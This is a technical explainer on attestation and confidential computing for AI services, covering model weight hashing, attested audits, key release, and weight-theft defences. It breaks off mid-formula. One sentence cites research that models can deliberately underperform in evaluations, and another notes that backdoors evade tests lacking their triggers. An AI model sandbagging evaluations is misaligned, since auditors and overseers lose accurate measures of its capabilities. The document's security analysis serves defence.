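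Two programs in TEEs that have to verify each other face a further problem. If each must contain the other's hash, neither can be finished first, because adding a hash to a program changes that program's own hash. AWS uses a third party, called a measurement notary, to supply the hashes. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) proposes replacing the third party with a pair of programs that can each reconstruct the other's measurement. Its prototype reconstructs the measurements on Nitro Enclaves but does not carry out the full exchange of attestation documents. The method also depends on reproducible builds, since the reconstructed measurement has to match the running program.

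## How can a report cover the model weights?

An allowlist can identify the program that serves a model without identifying the model. The server usually loads the weights from a disk or over the network after the launch measurement is complete. Including them in that measurement would be slow. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. With 4 KB pages, the hypervisor on an AMD server would have to issue about 34 million update commands before the guest could run. Each model would also need its own server image, but providers prefer one generic loader for many models.

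As a result, a server running a model with 70 billion parameters and a server running one with 8 billion can send reports with identical measurements. A provider could charge for the larger model and run the smaller one, and the customer's checks would still succeed.

### Testing a model by its answers

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined whether customers could detect such a substitution through a service's API, the interface through which programs send it prompts. They simulated a dishonest provider and tested the known detection methods against it. Much of their work concerned quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory and computation.

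Most of the methods failed to detect quantized copies. Earlier researchers' classifiers could tell different models' writing apart with about 98% accuracy, but Cai and colleagues' classifiers identified quantized copies with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Asking a model what it is revealed its family at best, and a provider can change the answer with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message).

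A customer with a copy of the model could set both the copy and the provider's service to always choose the most probable next token, then compare their answers. When Cai and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy, probably because of differences in software and GPU arithmetic, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the provider changed the model. They also tried a statistical test that compares many sampled answers from the service with answers from the genuine model. The test had little power to detect a quantized copy of smaller models. On larger models, when the provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantized copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

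Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, gave the strongest evidence. But many providers do not return them, and the customer needs the genuine model for comparison, which rules out proprietary models. A provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Researchers are still improving these tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a method on 16 models, including cases where a service mixes genuine and substitute models or overrides their settings. The method still needs a reference fingerprint from a trustworthy copy of each model. Unlike attestation, which the provider must set up, black-box tests need no cooperation from the provider. But attestation can detect a change to a single weight, and it does not depend on which prompts the customer sends.

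### Recording the hash or fixing it in advance

The simplest way to include the weights is for the loader to hash them and extend a runtime register with the result, as measured boot does for software. Cohere's *verifying deployment* documentation, for example, describes using RTMR3 on Intel for measurements specific to the workload, such as the inference software and its configuration. The hash can also go into the caller-supplied data, together with the values that tie the report to a connection:

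```
caller-supplied data = H(nonce || public key || model hash)
```

The verifier then compares the model hash with a reference value. Imamura explains that the verifier can rely on the hash because the verifier has already checked the server program that calculated it. Without that check, a malicious loader could hash the approved model and run another. The customer also needs a report produced after the weights were loaded, since an earlier one won't contain the hash of the weights.

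Alternatively, the operator can put the expected hash in the guest's measured configuration and use a loader that refuses any other model. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, describes this arrangement in its *attestation architecture* documentation. A configuration file contains the model's hash, and the hash of that file is on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. The report therefore identifies the model before any of it has loaded. To change the model, however, the operator has to restart the guest with a new configuration, and relying parties have to accept a new measurement. A loader that only records hashes can switch models without a restart.

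Both methods can fail if the loader reads the files twice, first to calculate the hash and then to copy the weights to the GPU. The host controls the disk, so it can supply the genuine files for the first read and altered ones for the second. The loader can prevent this by reading all 140 GB only once, hashing each piece in the guest's protected memory and sending that same copy to the GPU. It must not answer any prompts until the final hash matches.

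In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, hashing a 15 GB model took about 28 seconds. At that rate, a 140 GB model would take more than four minutes.

### A hash tree for 140 GB of weights

Tinfoil (2026) uses dm-verity, the Linux feature that checks an operating system's disk against one root hash, to close the gap between checking the weights and using them. The company's Modelwrap tool puts the weights on a read-only disk image and builds a hash tree over it.

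For the 140 GB model, the tool divides the image into 4 KB blocks and calculates a 32-byte hash of each. Since 128 hashes fit into one block, each level of the tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below:

| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 |
| Second level | 2,087 |
| Third level | 17 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The four levels of hashes contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB, which adds 0.8% to the size of the weights. Tinfoil measured the same proportion on real models.

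When the inference program reads a block of weights, the kernel checks it against the root with at most five hashes, one for the block and one for each level of the tree.

The host cannot swap the weights between the check and their use, because the kernel first copies them into the guest's protected memory, then checks that copy and gives it to the program. If the program later needs a block that is no longer in memory, the kernel reads it from the disk and checks it again.

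Anyone can calculate the root hash of a public model. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and arranges the files in a fixed way so that repeated builds give the same image. To get the same root hash, a person must also use the same settings for the hash tree. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page lists these settings, including the block sizes, the hash algorithm and a salt, which is a value added to the input of each hash. Changing the salt gives a different root hash for the same weights.

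According to Tinfoil, checking the blocks makes the first load from a fast disk take about 80% longer. It does not slow inference once the weights are in the GPU's memory. Building the image, which is done once, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model.

### Signed and encrypted weights

A model's publisher can sign its files, for example with Sigstore's Model Transparency tool. Tinfoil points out that a valid signature does not protect files that the host can alter after the check. The publisher could sign the dm-verity root hash instead. The verifier would check the signature to confirm where the hash came from, and dm-verity would enforce the hash at every read. An older model's signature remains valid, so a relying party that wants a particular version still has to specify that version's hash.

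Authenticated encryption protects the weights from changes, just as it protects data on its way to an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The owner encrypts the weights with a secret key and releases the key only to a guest that has passed attestation. Nobody without the key can create a file that the guest will accept.

That is enough for the model owner, but not for the customer. The owner could encrypt a cheaper model with the same key, and the guest would accept it. The host could also supply an older file that the owner encrypted with that key. The customer therefore needs a report that identifies the model by its hash.

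For a proprietary model, the customer cannot calculate the reference value. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one fixed hash. If the hash behind the name never changes, the customer knows that the provider is serving the same weights as before, though not what those weights are. This would have settled some arguments about whether a provider had quietly made a model worse by changing its weights.

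### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that the measured software loaded exactly the approved weights. The verifier also has to know how that software behaves to conclude that those weights produced the answer, since a server could load the approved model alongside another one and send prompts to the second.

The hash does not show that the model is safe, unbiased or free of a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. A program's hash does not show these things either, but an auditor can read the program's source code to look for a backdoor. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

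Nor does the hash of the base model cover everything that determines an answer:

| Change | How it leaves the base hash unchanged | What the report also needs to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The server loads the original files and rounds the weights in memory | The precision setting, or the hash of a quantized copy |
| Adapter | The server adds a small set of extra weights to the base model | The adapter's hash |
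| System prompt | The server adds text to the prompt | The system prompt |
| Sampling settings | The server makes the choice of tokens more or less random | The settings, such as the temperature |

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model and its adapter together at startup. A separate attestation for each answer covers the model, the fixed system prompt, the inputs and the output. Chantasantitam and colleagues separately hash the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model processes.

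Operators can put fixed settings in the measured configuration, but customers often choose the temperature themselves. In that case, a verifier can rely on approved server code to apply the customer's choice, or ask for a report that covers the individual answer and includes the temperature.

When a provider quantizes the weights before deployment, the copy has a new hash that shows no connection to the original. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by quantizing the model inside a TEE, which hashes the original and the copy and attests to both hashes. This proves that the copy came from the original, but not that it performs equally well. In the paper's tests, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version, although the two also ran with different context sizes.

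### Attaching test results to a model

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system mainly for safety tests in which the model's developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The developer does not want to hand over the weights. The auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. An audit proceeds as follows:

1. A TEE starts the audit software, creates a key pair, and publishes an attestation of its software and public key.
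2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer encrypts the weights for the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model or the test program from interfering with the rest of the software.
4. The TEE attests to the result together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes this attestation in a transparency log.

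Before a TEE serves the audited model to users, it obtains the audit's attestation from the log and includes it in its own attestation. It shuts down if the hash of the weights it receives does not match the audited hash. It can also give the user an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can use this attestation to show a regulator that the answer came from a model that passed the audit.

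The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU, and used 500 prompts from each of three tests. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a GPU outside a TEE. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7, but according to their figures, that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, since the enclave cost only 2.2 times as much as the same number of processor cores outside an enclave.

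Chantasantitam and colleagues avoided that penalty by building their system, PAL*M, on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. The guest hashes an operation's inputs, runs the operation, and hashes the outputs. It then requests an Intel quote that covers these hashes, the name of the operation, a challenge from the requester and, if the operation used a GPU, the GPU's attestation. For a safety test, the quote would cover the model, the tokenizer, the test questions and the score. The system can also attest to training, fine-tuning, quantization and chat sessions, so a verifier could follow a chain of quotes from a training dataset to a model's answer.

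#### Hashing a dataset in any order

Training datasets are often too large for the guest's memory, so the program reads individual records from the host's disk, usually in random order. Extending a register with each record would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead use a multiset hash, which multiplies one number for each record:

```
dataset hash = h(record 1 || 1) × h(record 2 || 2) × ... × h(record n || n)   mod p
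```

Here h turns its input into a number, and p is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can update the hash as it reads. Each input includes the record's position in the dataset. If the host supplies record 9 when the program requests record 2, the program multiplies by h(record 9 || 2) instead of h(record 2 || 2), and the final hash is wrong.

A dataset's publisher will probably provide an ordinary hash, which the verifier cannot compare with this one. To link the two, the guest can compute both hashes once from the same data and attest to the pair.

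#### Measured overhead

Chantasantitam and colleagues compared each operation with the same work in a TDX guest without their measurements. These figures therefore leave out the cost of TDX itself. They give the added time as a share of the total running time:

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing a dataset | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
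| Fine-tuning three models | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing three models on MMLU | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |

The multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record regardless of the operation. That is short compared with the time to train on a record, but long compared with the time to preprocess one.

Attesting to a single prompt took 46–66% of the running time, mostly because the system hashed the whole model for one answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, the run took 43 seconds, compared with 15 without attestation. In a session of 50 prompts, attestation's share of the running time fell to 4–11%. A commercial server could reduce it further by hashing the weights once at startup and keeping them in protected memory, as *Trusted Model Environment* does.

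An audit may also need to examine a model's internal workings. Tinfoil (2026) describes a test in which the organization Pour Demain did this using vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in TEEs with eight H200 GPUs, and the overhead was 33–38%. Tinfoil supplied the platform for the test, but the result suggests that auditors can examine very large models this way without the extreme slowdown of the Nitro prototype.

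#### How long a result remains valid

A test result does not need a fresh nonce each time someone checks it. Imamura explains that the result records a completed computation, so one attestation can serve every later deployment of the same weights. The deployed server still has to supply fresh evidence that it is running those weights. If the manufacturer revokes the firmware version the test ran under, verifiers will reject the old attestation and the auditor will have to repeat the test.

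The attestation is also no more informative than the test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a TEE will record such a score like any other. A backdoor will not affect the score if no test question contains its trigger.

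## How are encrypted weights released only to an approved server?

A model owner can encrypt the weights before sending them to someone else's computer, but the server needs the decryption key to run the model. In attested key release, a key service sends the server that key only after the server's attestation report passes verification. The key service is the relying party, so its allowlist determines which software can read the weights.

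### From stored file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that can use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. The data key encrypts the weights. The key-encryption key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key and never leaves the key service:

```
stored weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)
wrapped key    = Encrypt(key-encryption key, data key)
```

The owner can keep both results in ordinary cloud storage. A typical data key is 32 bytes long, so the key service handles 32 bytes instead of the whole 140 GB model. The release then goes as follows:

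1. The host starts the approved guest and copies the stored weights and the wrapped key into it.
2. The guest creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The key service sends a nonce. The guest replies with the wrapped key, its temporary public key, and a report tied to both the nonce and the public key.
4. The key service verifies the report, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends back the result.
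5. The guest recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted channel.

Every message passes through the host. Even if a hostile host could read them all, it would not obtain the weights:

| Step | What the host holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The encrypted weights and the wrapped key | The key-encryption key, which stays in the key service |
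| 2 | Nothing new | The guest's private key |
| 3 | The nonce, the report and the public key | A valid report on a public key of its own |
| 4 | The data key, encrypted for the guest | The guest's private key |
| 5 | Encrypted memory and encrypted bus traffic | The keys inside the processor and the GPU |

The table applies only if the TEE is sound. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge a report for their own public key in step 3, and the key service would then encrypt the data key to that public key.

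The guest also has to check that the reply comes from the real key service, because anyone can encrypt a message with the guest's public key. Without this check, the host could supply its own data key along with a different model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a secure connection such as TLS for the exchange. They warn that a bug in the guest's TLS software could be devastating if it lets an attacker intercept the exchange.

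The size of the weights creates another risk, because a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with each key. AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, can process about 64 GiB in one operation, so a 140 GB model must be split into pieces, each with its own starting value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that encrypting several models with the same key makes an owner more likely to exceed such limits.

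### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the key service:

| Location | Who could misuse the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account | Securing the account |
| A machine belonging to the model owner | Anyone who takes over that machine | Building a secure key service |
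| Inside the TEE | Anyone who breaks the TEE or the software in it | Keeping the key through a restart |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, and some of these services can check reports from secure enclaves. But the provider has physical and network access to the service, so the model owner has to trust the company the TEE was meant to exclude.

An owner who runs the key service on a separate machine, perhaps with a different cloud firm, no longer has to trust the guest's cloud provider with the key. But the guest then has to reach the service over an outside network, and the owner has to write software that protects the keys and validates attestation reports. If that software checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker can get a malicious program approved.

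With the third option, the key service generates the key inside the TEE, and the key never leaves it. But some virtual-machine TEEs can't recover the key after a restart, because they have no persistent storage and no secret source of randomness from which to recreate it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of an enclave that never shuts down. If that enclave lost power and no other enclave held the key, nobody could decrypt the stored weights again.

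With any of these options, the owner should log every use of the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. An attacker with valid credentials cannot request the key while the service is offline.

### Getting the weights by editing the policy

A key service follows an access policy, and an administrator can usually change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the policy. In simplified form, the change looks like this:

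```
before:  allow decryption if the report contains measurement M

after:   allow decryption if the report contains measurement M
         or the request comes from the administrator's account
```

The key service then decrypts the weights at the attacker's request. Anyone who can change the policy and copy the encrypted files can therefore obtain the weights without defeating the TEE or forging a report.

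An attacker could make a subtler edit by adding the hash of a malicious program to the allowlist. They could then run that program in a genuine TEE, and the release would look normal in the key service's log.

Administrator accounts do get compromised. RAND (2024) cites dozens of AWS administrator keys, belonging to companies and universities, that were found in public software packages. Experts also told RAND about "break glass" accounts, which give certain staff, such as those in operations or legal departments, access to all the relevant encryption keys in an emergency.

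Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that running the key service on the owner's own machine eliminates the risk that an attacker will edit the policy. That claim seems too strong. An attacker could no longer get in through the cloud account, but someone still administers the owner's machine, and the same paper warns that anyone allowed to edit the policy can technically decrypt the model.

Moving the key service into a TEE helps if the policy is part of the measured program, because editing the policy then changes the measurement. But the owner still needs a way to approve new versions, and whoever controls those approvals has the same power as the administrator in the AWS example. Requiring two people to approve each change would force an attacker to compromise both. RAND recommends this for security-sensitive code at the top three of its five levels, and stresses that nobody should be able to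 bypass it.

### What RAND's top two levels require

RAND defines Security Level 4 (SL4) as likely to stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state-sponsored groups. Security Level 5 (SL5) should plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4, and SL5 includes everything in SL4. It sets three conditions:

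1. The TEE protects against physical attacks.
2. A key generated inside the TEE encrypts the weights, and that key is stored only there.
3. The code inside the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit confirms that the code uses the weights only as the AI workload requires and does not leak them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the second condition effectively requires the key service to run inside the TEE. At SL5, RAND also rules out any other way to retrieve the key, which excludes break-glass accounts.

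RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. But RAND wrote in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for production and that GPU versions lacked protection against physical attacks. It therefore recommended confidential computing "when available" and said that no organization could yet achieve SL5.

The most detailed later assessment comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) find that current commercial AI chips still fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE on the main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

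The draft calls for a chip that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. The weights would arrive encrypted from their origin, and only the chip would decrypt them. It would store its keys in a dedicated component that the host cannot access. Tamper protection would cover every part of the chip that handles unencrypted data, including the compute cores and memory, and the chip might erase its secrets if it detected an attack.

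Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several individually authorized operations to extract data. They consider two approaches promising. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that attests the sequence of tasks an accelerator runs and leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base. The second is to run only programs that someone has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This approach does not require the chipmaker's help but may complicate the developer's software.

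The draft concerns SL5, but RAND's condition on physical attacks also applies at SL4. A chip whose manufacturer excludes physical attacks from its threat model therefore fails the condition at both levels. New hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI developers to approach chipmakers while new designs are still at the architecture stage.

In the meantime, a developer can guard its own data center and limit how fast data can leave it. RAND suggests a hardware limit that would let out no more than, say, 5% of the weights' size in a year. For a 140 GB model, that is 7 GB a year, or about 220 bytes per second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model, but a busy chat service would also struggle to send its answers. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar limit and note that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs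 that have to leave.

### When the customer holds the machine

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that AI labs face growing demand from customers who insist on running models on infrastructure they control, including clouds within their own country's borders. Guards and bandwidth limits do not help a model owner when the customer runs the data center, and a contract can forbid copying the weights but cannot prevent it.

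NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the responsibilities for such a deployment among several parties:

| Party | Controls | Must not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The guest image, the encryption of the model and the key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Data owner | Users, network paths, logs and data retention | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
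| Platform operator | The host, its firmware, storage and networking | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, the verifier's policy and the key service | Administrative access to the host, by default |

A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers is both the data owner and the platform operator. It should not also be the key-release authority, because it could then approve a program that copies the weights. The model owner, or a third party that both sides trust, has to run the key service.

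The hospital also has reason to distrust the model owner, whose software will process patient records in memory the hospital cannot inspect. NVIDIA warns that confidential computing does not protect against a malicious guest image from the model provider. The hospital can restrict the guest's network connections, and both sides can agree in advance on the measured software, the network paths and what the system may log. For sensitive data, NVIDIA suggests the parties may also need a source-code review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build.

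NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference architecture in which each group of containers runs in its own small confidential virtual machine. When the workload needs the model's key, an agent inside the virtual machine contacts an external key service, which releases the key after checking the attestation evidence. The virtual machine also limits what the model owner's software can do to the customer's host, because the software and the host do not share an operating-system kernel.

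This stops a hospital administrator from copying the weights with ordinary tools, such as those that read memory or disks. But NVIDIA excludes side-channel and physical attacks from the design's threat model, so the TEE makes theft harder for a customer who holds the machine but does not rule it out.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for these deployments. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer," whereas existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model.

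In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for decrypting them. It lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence the server must provide. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key service, both sign the manifest.

The server requests a single-use challenge from the key service, which the specification calls a key broker. It then returns evidence from the processor and, if the manifest requires it, from the GPU.

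The broker also has to be configured in advance to apply a particular manifest. Siddique points out that if the party requesting the key supplies the manifest, valid signatures don't prove that it is the one the broker should apply. Requiring two signatures makes it harder for one administrator to change the conditions for releasing the key. But an attacker who controls the broker could make it accept a different manifest or release the key without any checks, so the broker needs as much protection as any other key service.

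#### What OPAQUE tested

According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD-based and Intel-based confidential servers in the Azure and Google clouds. These tests suggest that the protocol works with real attestation hardware, but they do not show that it withstands a customer who physically possesses the server, which is the situation the standard is meant for.

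The public test suite is much more limited. Its 91 checks cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, how the key is handled afterwards, and the records that link a modified model to its original. The reference software passes all 91, but Siddique describes this as a self-test, not an independent certification. The suite uses artificial certificates instead of the chipmakers' real ones and does not test the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

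The public demonstration doesn't use a TEE either. The broker and the server run in one ordinary Python process, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. This shows that the software makes the right decision when given correct evidence. A model owner would still have to test the hardware that will run the model.

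Siddique also notes that if the approved serving program has a function for exporting weights, it still has that function after passing attestation. Help Net Security adds that a signature made with a key extracted from the hardware looks the same to a broker as any other valid signature.

### What withdrawing a key can and cannot do

Suppose the hospital's license ends in March. The model owner can configure the key service to reject further requests, so a server that restarts in April won't be able to decrypt the weights. But a server that started in February already has the data key and the decrypted weights in memory, so it can keep running without contacting the key service again.

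The Weight Custody Manifest deals with this by requiring the server to renew its authorization at set intervals. If it fails to renew in time, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. The owner can therefore withdraw access by refusing the next renewal. A short interval cuts off access sooner, but a brief network failure could then stop the hospital's model.

Renewal depends on the approved software doing what the specification requires. Siddique says that deployments need a suitable source of time, since a host that could slow the guest's clock might postpone the deadline. He also warns that a Python program's record of wiping a key does not prove that the key is gone from memory. Wiping the key does not stop the model, because the weights are already decrypted. The guest must also erase the weights from its own memory and reset the GPU.

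No such mechanism can recall weights that someone has already copied out of the TEE. Rewrapping the data key under a new key-encryption key does not help, because the thief no longer needs either key. A thief who has only the data key can still decrypt any copy of the files encrypted with it. Re-encrypting the owner's copies with a new data key protects those copies, but not any that the thief already has.

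#### Why stolen ciphertext still matters

A thief who steals only the encrypted files can keep them until there is a way to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack. The thief might break into the key service years after the theft, or use advances in code-breaking or quantum computing.

A large quantum computer would threaten the exchange of the data key more than the encryption of the weights, because the public-key methods in common use are much more vulnerable to quantum attack than a cipher such as AES with a 256-bit key. A host that recorded the exchange could eventually recover the data key, unless the parties had used quantum-resistant encryption.

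The owner can reduce the risk by restricting access to the encrypted files. When retiring a model, the owner can also permanently delete the key-encryption key, which makes the wrapped data key useless even to someone who later takes over the key service. This works only if no backup of the key-encryption key exists and nobody has kept an unwrapped copy of the data key. A stolen model may lose commercial value as better ones appear, but any dangerous capabilities it has will remain.

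Unencrypted copies of the weights left over from training can also undermine this protection. If the owner trained the model outside a TEE, these copies existed before the data key did. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training the model inside a TEE or securing the training servers and destroying the unencrypted copies afterwards.

### Designs and deployments

Much of this work consists of proposals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present design principles but do not state that Anthropic serves Claude this way. NVIDIA's reference architecture is a blueprint for other companies, and OPAQUE released its specification as a developer preview. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but that does not mean their companies have adopted its requirements.

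Apple has deployed Private Cloud Compute and Meta has built a confidential AI service, both mainly to keep users' requests private from the company that runs the service. These systems show that large companies can use attestation for AI inference, but they are not evidence that a developer has entrusted its most valuable weights to a customer's hardware.

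## How can a customer check a whole inference service before sending a prompt?

A prompt to a commercial AI service passes through many machines, and a customer who verifies only the GPU server's attestation learns nothing about the others. A gateway may decrypt the prompt, a load balancer picks a group of GPU servers, and a scheduler combines the prompt with other customers' requests. A cache may keep intermediate results for the next message, and a logging system may record errors along with the text that caused them. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its service, gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of requests while engineers investigate a fault.

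The customer can encrypt the prompt so that only attested servers can decrypt it, and the gateways then carry only ciphertext. Alternatively, the attested servers can refuse to connect to any server that has not passed attestation, so the customer needs to check only the point of entry. Apple's design relies on the first remedy. *C8s* uses the second by default and offers the first as an option.

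### Servers that admit only attested servers

*C8s* adapts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines. Kubernetes runs applications in pods, groups of one or more containers, and a control plane decides which machine runs each pod. Cloud firms often operate the control plane, and their customers cannot attest it, so *C8s* treats it as hostile.

By default, each pod runs in its own confidential virtual machine and joins the service as follows:

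1. The pod attests itself and a new public key to a certificate service, which also runs in a TEE.
2. If the report passes, the certificate service issues a certificate for that key, valid for a matter of hours.
3. Whenever two pods connect, each demands the other's certificate and encrypts the traffic between them.

If a hostile control plane adds its own server to the list of destinations for prompts, an attested pod may try to connect to it. The connection fails before the pod sends anything because the server has no valid certificate. The control plane can still shut pods down or refuse to start them.

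If the certificate service fails, running pods continue until their certificates expire, but new pods cannot join. The service normally runs as several copies that share a signing key held only in protected memory. If every copy stops at once, the key is lost, and the operator has to attest a replacement by hand.

#### What the customer checks

The customer's software first attests the certificate service and downloads the signed allowlist. It then attests the ingress, the server that receives outside traffic. The ingress reuses each attestation report for several minutes, using a signed timestamp called the freshness beacon, to avoid producing a new report for every request.

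Suppose the certificate service signs the time 12:00 and the ingress puts that signature into a new report. The report can't have been produced before 12:00, because the signature didn't exist yet. With a five-minute limit, a customer would accept the report at 12:04 but reject it at 12:06. The design puts the signature in the report's caller-supplied data and the ingress's public key in a separate field. AMD and Intel reports have only one field for caller-supplied data, so an implementation would probably have to hash the two values together.

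The customer never sees a report from the pod that runs the model. A bug in the certificate service's checks could let in a malicious pod without the customer noticing. The ingress also briefly decrypts each prompt inside its own TEE before forwarding it.

A customer who does not want to trust the ingress can encrypt the prompt for the pods directly. The customer's software encrypts the prompt once with a random key, then encrypts that key separately for each pod in a pool. Each pod adds about 64 bytes to the message, so a pool of 100 adds about 6.4 KB. A router reads an unencrypted hint about the destination and forwards the rest. Any pod in the pool can decrypt the message, so the request still succeeds if one pod shuts down.

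#### One virtual machine per pod or per node

An operator can instead put a whole Kubernetes node, with all its pods, into one confidential virtual machine, which lets the pods share a GPU. With one virtual machine per pod, each pod needs its own GPU or hardware partition, because GPU confidential mode ties the protected state to a single virtual machine. But only the Linux kernel separates pods on a shared node, so someone who exploits the kernel can read other pods' memory. *C8s* therefore advises operators who use this arrangement to give each customer separate nodes.

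The company that develops *C8s* wrote the paper, which contains no performance measurements or security tests. Its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks. The system controls which container images start, but not what they do afterwards.

### The five requirements of Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed the original Private Cloud Compute (PCC) around five requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | Main methods on Apple's own servers |
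|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The service uses personal data only to answer the request, then deletes it | The server deletes request data after answering and changes its disk encryption keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not just company policy | Gateways lack the decryption keys, and servers run only code that Apple has signed |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage | The servers have no remote shell, debugging mode or general-purpose logging |
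| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the system broadly | Requests are anonymous, and each one is readable by only a few servers |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | Apple publishes its measurements and software images |

The third requirement makes server failures harder to diagnose. An engineer cannot log in to a failing server and look at its memory. Only metrics and log entries that Apple has specified in advance can leave the server.

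Apple also tries to limit the damage from its programming mistakes. The server handles the first stage of each request in a separate address space, so a bug there does not automatically expose the rest of the system. It regularly replaces the address spaces that have held user data, in case deletion missed something.

### From the user's device to the server

The device checks the servers before it encrypts anything for them:

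1. The device prepares the prompt, the choice of model and the settings. It separates these from a small amount of metadata that the load balancer needs for routing.
2. It sends the metadata through a relay to Apple's load balancer, which suggests several servers that are likely to be free.
3. It checks each server's certificate and attestation. The software measurements must match a release in Apple's public transparency log.
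4. It encrypts the request and encrypts the request's key to the public keys of the servers that passed.
5. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.

The load balancer can choose among the servers that passed the checks, but it cannot add another after step 4, because that server could not decrypt the request. The Secure Enclave, a part of the processor, holds the decryption keys and prevents software from copying them.

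### Making one user hard to target

Apple assumes that a well-equipped attacker with physical access might defeat a single server's hardware. The attacker could then read whatever that server processes. PCC defends against this by preventing the attacker from directing a chosen person's requests to that server.

This requires hiding the person's identity from the load balancer. A service still has to reject requests from people who are not entitled to use it, so each request carries a single-use credential based on RSA blind signatures. In simplified form, an issuer signs a token m without seeing it. The issuer has a public modulus n, a public exponent e and a private exponent d, and the device chooses a random number r:

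```
device sends:           m × r^e                       mod n
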